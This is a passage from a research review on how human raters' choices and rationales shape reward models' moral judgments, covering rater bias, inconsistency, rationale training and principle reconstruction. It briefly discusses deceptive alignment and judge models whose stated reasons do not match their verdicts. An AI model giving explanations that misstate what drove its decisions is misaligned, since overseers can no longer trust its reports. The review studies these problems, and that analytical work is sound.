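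Omission bias is different because people have it too, though more weakly than the model. Part of the model's bias may be the human bias exaggerated by training. Another part may arise because raters are judging advice rather than deciding what to do themselves. A rater who would personally report a dishonest employer might still choose the answer that tells a stranger to wait and see a lawyer. The model would then learn what the rater wants from a chatbot rather than the rater's view on whistleblowing.

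The tendency to answer "no" may not be a moral pattern. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models answer survey-style questions, reports that they lean toward "no" whether the word signals agreement or disagreement. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to separate the effects of the verdict, the word and the position of the option. Huang varied whether the model was asked if it approved or if it opposed, and whether "yes" or "no" came first. In some trials, neutral labels such as A and B replaced both words.

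On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 toward "no". The word accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. The model's bias toward rejecting the proposed action was indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, but it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, regardless of how Huang labeled that verdict. When models stated their decisions in free text, those decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings. Researchers looking for moral patterns in a reward model should therefore have it score complete answers that differ in what they recommend, since scores for "yes" and "no" could reflect the words alone.

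Omission bias is more robust. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts omission bias only if it persists when the question is reframed, and every model tested showed some. Within a model family, larger models tended to show less. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias further, but biased some answers toward action.

### Ratings that do not repeat

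The way developers collect choices can also create patterns in the data that don't reflect anyone's beliefs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people often give opinions on subjects they have never thought about, partly to be cooperative.

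They looked for raters who had contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | What the score reflects | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases |
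|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a need to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whatever seemed important at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
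| Genuine preference | A real view, here not yet settled | A reply agreeing that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These proportions are weak evidence about moral judgments in general. The sample included only cases where the rater had been inconsistent, so it could not include stable preferences. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. Three of those were constructed preferences, and the fourth was the unsettled genuine preference.

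The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to moral judgment because people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 raters had scored. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

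That rater's scores are hard to explain by any moral view. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and another pair is less clearly so. One prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps" to discover an app's vulnerabilities. A rater gave the first 93 and the second 12. The direction of the difference is odd, but the prompts do differ in ways that someone might care about.

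### Who disappears when developers filter raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If that is right, inconsistent raters make the combined judgment more permissive as well as noisier.

The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% figure follows from its detailed results. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all the raters, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper also doesn't report how many labels would change with a random half of the raters. Some would, since many prompts must be close calls. The permissive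 tendency could also be partly an effect of the scale. People who click at random average about 50, so they will look permissive next to careful raters who put most prompts above that.

A more serious problem is that raters could be counted as inconsistent without contradicting themselves. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

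In an invented example, two raters score five prompts about self-harm. The first gives them 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90. The second gives 10 to a worried parent asking about warning signs, 20 to a nurse asking about first aid, and 90 or more to three requests for methods. The variance is 10 for the first rater and at least 1,360 for the second. If their ratings vary equally across random sets of prompts, the second rater has a higher ratio of variance on similar prompts to variance on random ones. A filter that removes raters with high ratios would therefore remove the second rater, who paid more attention to who was asking and why.

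So this filter could remove real judgments, including ones that raters can't put into words. The risk is greatest when the person designing the test doesn't notice a distinction. Most of Cushman and colleagues' participants couldn't articulate the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A researcher who also couldn't might treat two cases that differ in this way as equivalent, and then count everyone who rated them differently as unreliable.

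Asking the same question again avoids this problem. If a rater gives the same answer weeks later, the judgment is stable whether or not anyone can explain it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in another session where possible, and estimate that repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. Developers should be careful about discarding whole raters for inconsistency too, because the least consistent choices in the kidney studies were the informative close calls. It would make more sense to give unstable answers less weight and keep the rater's stable ones.

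### When raters share a mood

Repeating questions doesn't catch every problem with how preference data is collected, because working conditions can affect a whole group of raters consistently. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend weeks reading about abuse and suicide may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. They have no direct evidence from preference data and rely instead on reports about content moderators, who often do similar work under similar contracts.

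The mathematics shows why such an effect would matter if it exists. Let p be the share of raters who would normally choose the more comforting of two answers, f the fraction of choices made under strain, and d the amount by which strain raises the chance of choosing that answer. The share in the data is then

p + f × d

Suppose that raters would normally split evenly between comfort and the alternative, that a fifth of the choices come from people under strain, and that strain makes those people 15 percentage points more likely to choose comfort. The share of choices favoring comfort then rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a score difference of log(53/47), or about 0.12, in favor of comfort. Collecting more data in the same conditions won't remove this difference. Random errors, like the labels that Wu reversed, pull the two scores closer together but don't favor either kind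 of answer.

Tuning can make that small difference much larger. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behavior. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a λ of 0.1, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would then give the comforting one 77% of the time. This amplification may help explain how chatbots could end up with a much stronger omission bias than the people who trained them.

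Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for comforting answers should grow the longer they work with distressing material, and should show up in answers about loss and loneliness but hardly at all in answers about facts. Only companies with records of who rated what, and when, can check the first prediction. If it is true, it would also make it harder to say where a moral pattern comes from, because the choices would be the raters' own, but the same people might have chosen differently after a break from the work.

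### Crossing raters with base models

To separate these sources, a developer could have two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. The developer would then train four reward models, one for each combination of rater group and one of two base models, and test them on new pairs that differ only in the moral feature of interest. The table shows what to expect if a pattern comes from a single source.

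| Source of the pattern | Same base model, different raters | Same raters, different base models |
|---|---|---|
| Something specific to one group of raters | Pattern changes | Pattern stays |
| Something specific to one base model | Pattern stays | Pattern changes |
| Something shared by all four, such as the rating task, common web text or a widespread intuition | Pattern stays | Pattern stays |

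Christian and colleagues made the comparison in the right-hand column, at least for single words. They also came close to the comparison in the middle column by training the same base models on two different preference datasets, and found that the choice of dataset made little difference to agency and communion. But the datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their judgments. Reblitz-Richardson compared two chat models built on the same Llama 3.1 base, one tuned by Meta and the other by Ai2, and only Meta's acted against its own moral judgment under pressure. The base model therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two developers' methods differ in far more than their raters. None of these studies changed only the raters.

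The last row of the table would need further tests. As a simple control, the developer could train a reward model on the same pairs with the choices shuffled at random. Any moral pattern that remains can't have come from the raters. To check whether the rating task has an effect, the developer could randomly assign raters to different versions of it, such as with and without a long run of distressing prompts beforehand. The developer should also vary the number of rater choices used in training, because the base model's influence in Christian and colleagues' experiments depended on how much preference data the reward model was then trained on.

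Even a perfect version of this experiment might not show how much of a pattern came from the raters and how much from the base model. Suppose both groups of raters slightly prefer answers in which harm is only a side effect, but the pattern appears only in reward models built on one of the two base models. The raters supplied the preference, and only that base model had a feature that could represent it. The pattern depended on both, so there would be no good way to assign a percentage to each, although the developer would still have learned which base model to use.

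## Do raters' written rationales make reward models better or worse?

Choices alone often can't show whether raters care about what an answer says or only about its length, but a written rationale might. A rater who writes "the drinking joke would humiliate the family" has at least named something other than length. But the rationale may be untrue, like the reasons some of Wu's raters gave for answers they had rejected, or it may leave out what mattered most.

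Experiments have had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment, a judge model trained to copy raters' rationales did slightly worse than one trained only on their choices. In a 2026 experiment, judge models rewarded for finding the same faults that raters found did clearly better than those rewarded only for the right verdict. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers used the rationales. Almost none of the evidence is about moral judgments.

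### Copying what raters wrote

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had raters justify every choice, and they also tested whether those justifications were useful for training. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as a pairwise judge, a generative reward model that compares both answers at once. One version learned by imitation, predicting each next word of the raters' text. The other learned to produce only the number of the better answer. The training data covered about 6,600 tasks.

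They tested both versions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer. The average gives all four categories equal weight.

| Test category | Trained on full rationales | Trained on choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat comparisons | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 90.9% | 93.1% |
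| Math and code | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| Average | 88.1% | 90.0% |

The judge trained with rationales scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained without them, and math and code account for 1.5 of those points. In the other three categories, the average gap is about half a point. The judge with rationales did better on the hard chat comparisons, which the researchers consider closest to what their raters were doing. It did worse on safety, which tests whether a judge prefers the right response to a dangerous request. But the training data contained no unsafe prompts, so the raters never explained a preference of that kind.

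The researchers suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. They add that the dataset was small and the raters' explanations were free-form, so a larger or more structured dataset could lead to a different conclusion.

The raters' text also wasn't very informative. Raters got little guidance on how to write a justification, apart from how to refer to the two answers. Only about half of the sentences that named a winner contained the word "because". The judge had to learn to write the whole justification, typically about 100 words, before a verdict of a few words, so much of its training went into imitating the raters' writing.

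A gap of 1.9 points is also small for this experiment. When the researchers gave the judge one justification per pair instead of up to three, its score fell by 2.0 points. They saved several copies of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable.

Reward models that score one answer at a time scored 91.5% to 94.1%, higher than either judge. Even the judge that learned from choices alone scored lower than all of these models, so the gap doesn't show that rationales are harmful. The researchers suspect that comparing two answers at once is harder. The best of the reward models had also learned from separate ratings of how helpful each answer was.

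### Rewarding a judge for finding the same faults

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team let their judge model write its own reasons and checked whether these matched the raters' reasons. They did not ask it to copy the raters' prose.

To make this possible, they first took the free-form rationales that expert raters wrote for HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset, and had GPT-5 split each one into single reasons. In one example, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and the raters preferred the second set. GPT-5 split their comments into four reasons: the first set never names the product, uses hashtags, and breaks the limit, while the second set leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

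Two OpenAI models judged the same pair, and both chose the second set. The larger model, o3, found three of the four points, while the smaller o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini cited the emojis as a strength and credited the second set for its "Under 100 Characters" label without checking that the ads were that short.

The researchers call their measure rationale consistency. The judge lists its reasons, and another model pairs them with the raters' reasons, using each reason at most once so that one vague complaint can't match everything. Each pair gets a score from 0 to 1. The score for a comparison is the sum of its pair scores divided by the number of reasons the raters gave, and rationale consistency is the average over all comparisons. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. A score of 1.0 is not a realistic target, because two people who agree on a verdict would list somewhat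 different reasons.

For training, the researchers used a related score that also depends on order. Suppose the raters gave four reasons, and the first and third reasons on the judge's list match two of them. At each match, one calculates what share of the judge's list so far has matched, which gives 1/1 and 2/3. Adding these and dividing by four gives 0.42. If the same two matches had come fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The reward is then

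reward = rationale score × verdict score

where the verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the raters' choice and 0 otherwise. A good list of reasons earns nothing if the verdict is wrong, and a right verdict earns nothing if none of the reasons match. When the researchers tried rewarding the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that didn't follow from its own reasoning.

They trained two sizes of Qwen model this way and compared them with models trained identically, except that only the verdict counted.

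| Test | Smaller model, verdict only | Smaller model, verdict × reasons | Larger model, verdict only | Larger model, verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (subtle differences between answers) | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Safety part of RM-Bench | 91.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, math, code) | 70.0% | 79.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The comparison is well matched, and the gains on JudgeBench are large. A language model tuned with the larger judge also benefited, scoring 69% on a creative writing test, compared with 62% when the judge had learned from verdicts alone. However, the safety results, the closest to morality, improved by only 1.5 points for the smaller judge and not at all for the larger one.

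Training on verdicts alone made the judge's explanations worse. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, which suggests that the judge was picking a winner and then praising it. Such reasons almost disappeared with the combined reward. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 25% to 21% with verdicts alone but rose to 37% with the combined reward. On creative writing judged by different raters, the combined reward raised it only from 24% to 25%. Much of what the judge learned may therefore have been what HelpSteer3's raters tend to mention.

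Wang and colleagues at Alibaba call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training because appearing cooperative helps it pursue some other goal. Nothing in their experiments suggests that the judges had hidden goals.

Other recent work also favors rewarding a judge for matching people's reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge was rewarded for making the same main arguments as HelpSteer3's raters. After about 70 training steps, it began to outperform a judge trained on verdicts alone, and it stayed ahead. *EnGRICH* (2026) applies criteria from people's critiques to comparisons that include only a choice, and reports gains on seven benchmarks. If this works generally, developers would need written reasons for only some of their data.

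### The reasons that the Qwen method discards

When GPT-5 splits a rationale, it has instructions to remove "subjective and vague comments" and keep only specific faults that it can verify in the answers. It also ignores neutral remarks and points on which the raters contradict each other.

For example, a user insisted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized one of her ministers. One rater preferred the second answer because it was "less subjective". GPT-5 discarded that remark but kept the complaint that no source supported a claim in the first answer. This filter is sensible for factual questions, since nobody can check a judge against a remark like "Response 2 is better".

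For moral judgments, the filter could remove the very intuitions that raters have to offer. A rater with an unexplained intuition might write, "I can't say why, but the first answer feels cruel." GPT-5 would presumably drop this because it is subjective and doesn't point to any particular sentence, although it may be the most honest rationale anyone wrote about the pair. A specific fault that a rater invented to fill the box would be more likely to pass the filter.

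The reward makes this worse, because it would teach the judge to leave out reasons the raters didn't give. Suppose a judge notices that an answer defends using a patient's death as a means, which none of the raters put into words. If the judge lists this observation after two reasons that match two of the raters' four, it scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 4, or 0.50. If it lists the observation first, the matches drop to second and third place, and it scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29. If it gives only the observation, it scores 0, the same as for a wrong verdict.

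The intuition could still affect the verdict, because the judge earns a reward only if it agrees with the raters' choice. The easiest way to earn that reward might be to base the verdict on the unstated feature and list the reasons raters usually give, much like the people in Haidt's theory. High rationale consistency would not reveal this, because it measures whether two lists of reasons match, not whether the judge's list produced its verdict.

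### Rationales that no rater wrote

Human rationales are expensive, so some researchers have had language models write them. In Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, a model received a prompt, two answers and the recorded choice, and explained why the chosen answer was better. The researchers then tuned a language model with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, and added a second goal:

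loss = ordinary preference loss − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt and the choice)

The tuned model learns to prefer the chosen answer and to explain that preference. The number γ sets how much the rationales count.

On one dataset, a model tuned on 9,000 choices beat an untuned version about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. With rationales added, 3,000 choices were enough to reach that rate, and more data raised it above 66%. In another dataset, the chosen answers were somewhat longer than the rejected ones, and the model tuned on choices alone wrote answers about 60% longer than those from the model tuned with rationales. This suggests that rationales can keep a model from exaggerating a feature of the chosen answers, such as length.

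The benefit depended on the content of the rationales, not just on having more text to learn from. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each one explained some other pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct rationales. When they reversed the meaning of the rationales, the resulting model won 10%. General rationales, which mention qualities like clarity or conciseness, led to faster learning than detailed ones, probably because the same points apply to many pairs.

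These rationales are strictly post hoc justifications, because the model wrote them after being given the rater's choice. They contain no information about the rater beyond that choice, and add only the model's prediction of why people prefer such answers. That prediction may be good when the reason is conciseness, but for a moral choice it would probably be the most familiar reason, whether or not it was the rater's.

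Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters to judge pairs of responses by learning from its own rationales. The model judged each pair several times and wrote a rationale each time. The researchers then trained it to prefer the rationales that led to the raters' choice over those that didn't. They present it as an advantage that the method needs only the raters' choices, because people often find it hard to put the reasons for a preference into words.

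The judge was right on 72.4% of comparisons of creative texts, compared with 69.4% for a scoring model trained on the same data. The two were nearly equal on math and code.

But the rationales themselves made little difference on ordinary tests, where a version of the judge that gave verdicts without explaining them did about equally well. The rationales did help when the researchers deliberately biased the training data. Each training pair had a correct and an incorrect answer to a math problem, and in some pairs the researchers padded the correct answer by repeating it. They then tested the judges on pairs where the incorrect answer was padded instead. Once more than a third of the training pairs were biased, the judge without rationales did significantly worse than the judge with them. A similar bias in writing style had the same effect once it was in more than a fifth of the pairs.

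Ye and colleagues also found that, as training went on, GPT-4o rated the judge's explanations as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one case, the judge compared two solutions to an arithmetic problem, one of which contained a subtraction error. It chose the correct solution, but its explanation called the other one "straightforward and accurate". Training checked only the verdict, so the judge could improve at choosing without basing its choices on the reasons it wrote.

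### Predicting one rater at a time

Rationales might be more useful for predicting a particular person's choices than for learning what raters prefer on average. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 professional raters at Amazon, using conversations from the dataset by Bai and colleagues. Twenty-one raters judged 100 pairs of answers for helpfulness, and 21 judged 100 pairs for harmlessness; some did both. They could choose either answer or declare a tie. Later, they watched a recording of their own session and explained aloud what they had been thinking.

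The researchers tested existing language models rather than training a reward model. They showed the models one to eight of a rater's earlier judgments, with or without the spoken reasons, and asked them to predict the same rater's judgments of other pairs. With three options, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the language model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
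| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and a log of mouse and keyboard activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Spoken reasons helped the most, while the activity logs reduced accuracy. On average, raters took just under a minute to make a choice and about five minutes to explain it. The explanations raised accuracy on helpfulness by 3.6 points, a statistically significant gain. The gain on harmlessness, the closest thing to a moral judgment in any of these experiments, was only 1.6 points and not significant.

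Averaged over all the setups the researchers tried, the language models' predictions were not significantly better than always guessing each rater's most frequent answer. That simple rule is hard to beat for harmlessness, because many raters usually declared a tie. The models did learn something about individual raters, though. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that rater's answer correctly in about 36% of cases, while always predicting the majority view would have been wrong every time.

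He and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have been partly rationalizing, even with the recording in front of them. Reasons can help predict someone's later choices without having caused earlier ones. A person who always says that politeness matters may be revealing something about their taste, whether or not politeness drove their earlier choices.

### Why the results differ

The training method probably matters most. NVIDIA trained its judge to copy rationales, while Qwen rewarded its judge for reaching the same conclusions in its own words. Ye and colleagues' experiment supports this view. On creative texts, training their judge only to imitate good explanations raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 54.6%, while training it to prefer good explanations over bad ones raised it to 72.4%. A judge that only imitates can learn what explanations generally sound like without learning when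 each one applies. For example, "answer 1 has a logical error" may be a good reason for one pair of answers but a bad one for the next.

The quality of the reasons differed too. NVIDIA's judge learned from whatever raters typed, including sentences that stated only which response won, whereas the Qwen researchers turned the rationales into short lists of checkable faults. The amount of data ranged from about 6,600 tasks in NVIDIA's experiment to 120,000 comparisons of creative texts in Ye and colleagues' work, and the underlying models were about a year newer in the Qwen study. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

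Whether rationales help also depends on how easily people can state the reason for a preference. In the experiment with padded math answers, the reason was a mistake, which is easy to point out. Writing reasons would have drawn the judge's attention to the mistake and away from the padding. When people can't articulate a moral distinction, rationales could make the judge worse, because a judge that learns from them would give more weight to whatever the raters wrote about. Nobody seems to have tested this.

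The existing datasets can hardly test whether rationales help reward models learn moral judgments. NVIDIA's instructions told raters to consider, in order, whether an answer followed the user's instructions, was correct, was well formatted and was clear. They didn't mention harm or fairness. When the researchers had a language model classify the rationales by topic, 77.5% dealt with helpfulness and 61.4% with correctness, but only 0.6% with politeness and 0.5% with empathy. HelpSteer3 covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. Results from such data are good evidence about how to train a model to judge how useful an answer is, but they reveal little about how it would judge cruelty or betrayal.

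### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have randomly assigned raters to give or not give reasons for moral comparisons, and then trained reward models on the results. The studies above can't substitute for that experiment. NVIDIA trained its choice-only judge on data from raters who had to explain their choices. The judge's higher score shows that the text of the rationales wasn't useful in that form, but it doesn't show what the raters would have chosen if nobody had asked them why.

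Some researchers assume that asking raters for reasons improves their choices. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba write that giving reasons makes raters evaluate more carefully, and cite NVIDIA's datasets in support. *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents that operate computers, required raters to write down their reasoning to discourage snap judgments. The written reasoning also gave senior reviewers something to examine when raters disagreed, which is useful even if it doesn't improve the raters' choices. But neither project compared its raters with others who gave no reasons, and agreement between NVIDIA's raters was only moderate before filtering. Developers who want to capture moral intuitions may also prefer snap judgments.

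Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. That might make their choices more stable, but it could also favor criteria that are easy to put into words.

A useful experiment would randomly assign raters to three groups. One would only choose, another would choose and then explain, and the last would explain before choosing. Each rater should stay in one group, since explaining one choice can affect the next. All groups would judge the same pairs, including some that differ only in whether harm is a means or a side effect and others only in whether it involves physical contact, a distinction people find easier to explain.

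The researchers would then train one reward model per group on the choices alone. Since none of these models would have seen the rationales, any difference between them beyond the usual variation would come from asking for reasons. The researchers could then measure the effect of the text separately by adding the rationales to the training data for the last two groups' models.

The first stage would not take much labeling time. Suppose that 65% of raters who only choose prefer the side-effect answer, and that explaining first lowers this to 60%. Each group would need about 1,500 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the change, or more if each rater judges many similar pairs. At the speeds He and colleagues measured for harmlessness, the three groups would take about 330 hours in total, less than half of the roughly 800 hours people spent labeling and reviewing for *OSReward*. Training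 the reward models would require more data, but a developer would already know whether asking for reasons had changed the choices.

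## How much of a set of choices can be restated as principles?

Unlike a rationale, which explains one choice, a good list of principles should account for thousands. Researchers can therefore measure how much is lost when they put choices into words. They find principles that fit a preference dataset, hide the raters' choices, and ask a judge to choose again using only the list. The share of choices the judge reproduces is the reconstruction accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, because each pair has two answers.

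### From choices to a list

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for finding such principles. Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces judgments, and this method runs in the other direction:

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
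2. A clustering program groups the proposals by meaning and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model tests every remaining principle on every pair. For each principle, it votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that are wrong too often or apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.
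5. An AI judge receives the finished list and reconstructs the choices, preferably on pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

The model that writes the proposals already knows what the rater chose, so they are post hoc justifications and must be tested. When the researchers left out steps 3 and 4, accuracy fell in all four of the settings they tried. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a principle can fit the choices well even if no rater used it.

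Another difficulty is that the AI judge favors some answers over others even without a list. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four raters, the judge did about as well without the list as with it. The researchers then reversed every choice and built a list from the reversed data. On the full dataset, the judge matched 34% of the reversed choices without a list, which implies that it matched about 66% of the original ones. With a list, it matched 61% of the reversed choices, so a list can convey something the judge would not have supplied. But reversing every choice changes only one fact, that these "raters" like what people usually dislike, and a few principles can convey that.

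### About two choices in three

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran the method with six language models on three datasets. AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions, Chatbot Arena contains votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions, and many of the conversations in PRISM are about values or controversial topics. Each final list had 30 principles. The AI judges' reconstruction accuracy on new pairs averaged 64.5%.

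The researchers also tried a refined version, which discards weak proposals early and has a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing their errors. This raised the average to 65.5%. They also tried replacing the AI judge with a vote among the principles, choosing the answer in each pair that got the most votes. The table gives the average over the six models.

| Dataset | AI judge, original lists | Majority vote, original lists | AI judge, refined lists | Majority vote, refined lists |
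|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 65% | 61% | 68% | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | 60% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| PRISM | 68% | 63% | 68% | 67% |

PRISM, which has the most discussion of values, was no harder to reconstruct than the other two. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to write down moral preferences, but Clifford and colleagues don't report how well their judges would have done without a list of principles.

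With the original lists, the AI judge and the majority vote chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them must match the rater, so we can calculate that both were right on about 49% of the pairs, only the judge on 15%, only the vote on 11%, and neither on 24%.

Many of the original principles were too narrow to be useful. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of them applied to no more than 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two pairs in 520. At least half were right on every training pair they applied to, but the median accuracy on new pairs was about 60%, because the principles had captured accidents of the training data.

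A dataset also has no single correct list of principles. On PRISM, lists from two models had almost the same reconstruction accuracy, 65.7% and 66.0%. Under one list, better answers show understanding of the user's concern and focus on relationships, while under the other they give detailed cleaning steps and practical advice about cash flow. Someone who read only the first list would get quite a different idea of what PRISM's raters care about than someone who read only the second.

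### Why a list does not settle cases

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying mother that her brother is in prison. One answer advises telling the mother gently, and the other advises saying that he is abroad and can't get home. If the principles are "be honest", "spare people pointless suffering" and "respect the privacy of relatives", honesty favors the first answer and the other two favor the second.

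A majority vote favors the second answer, while someone who ranks honesty highest would choose the first. An AI judge could choose either, depending on how it weighs honesty against a mother's last days. They can disagree without misreading any principle because the list has no rule about whether two lesser considerations can outweigh a greater one, or whether deathbeds are an exception. Whoever applies the list has to supply that rule, so Clifford and colleagues argue that reconstruction accuracy measures the list and the judge together.

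Even a single principle can be ambiguous. When two models both considered one of the original principles relevant to a pair, they voted for the same answer about 72% of the time. When a model repeated the task, its votes matched its earlier ones 80.5% of the time. So some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within individual models, but models also seem to interpret the same words differently.

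Refining the principles did little to make models apply them more consistently. Different models' votes on a single principle matched 73% of the time instead of 72%, and the models agreed slightly less often about whether a principle was relevant. Refinement had more effect on the list as a whole. Agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the judge's lead over the vote in accuracy shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9. Many refined principles contain an exception, such as one that favors specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". With the original lists, the judge had probably been compensating for bad principles with its own sense of which answer was better.

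### Comparing a list with a reward model

No method could recover every choice, so a reward model trained on the same choices is a fairer standard than 100% accuracy. Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract 32 features from each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. They used these features to predict the raters' choices and trained an ordinary reward model for comparison.

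The scores below are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The last column shows how much of the reward model's improvement over 0.5 the features kept.

| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
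| Bai and colleagues' dataset | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. This figure somewhat overstates how much people could put into words, because the predictions used the numerical features, not their English descriptions. Only about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset had descriptions that reliably tracked them.

The lowest share is for the dataset by Bai and colleagues, which includes the comparisons about harm. Most of the loss happened before anyone tried to describe anything, so the low share does not show that moral judgments are especially hard to describe. Movva and colleagues built their features from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the answers, and predicting directly from the embeddings gave a score of only 0.647. The reward model scored 0.142 higher than that, which accounts for most of the 0.202 gap between the reward model and the features.

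One reason for the gap may be that these embeddings left out the prompt. Whether a refusal is the better answer depends on the request, and adding terms for how the answer relates to the prompt raised the score from 0.647 to 0.674. The rest of the gap is unexplained, and unstated moral judgment could account for some of it.

The reward models weren't especially accurate either. On Community Alignment, where the AUC was 0.769, the reward model predicted 68.6% of new choices correctly. The AUC values for Chatbot Arena and PRISM are lower, so reward models would probably predict between 60% and 70% of choices correctly on those datasets too. The two research groups prepared the data differently, but a capable judge using a list of 30 principles seems able to come fairly close to a reward model's accuracy on those two datasets.

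Movva and colleagues also ran inverse constitutional AI on five datasets and compared its top ten principles for each with their own top ten features. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed one of the strongest patterns in Chatbot Arena, which was that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often preferred a toxic answer to a refusal, and a developer relying on the principles would not have known that the data rewarded this preference.

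A principle can accurately describe raters' choices and still mislead readers about the reasons for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. A principle such as "avoid bringing up the environment" would recover many of those choices. It might also suggest that the raters opposed environmentalism, but three quarters of them described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that they disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question.

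### How much of the loss is unstated judgment?

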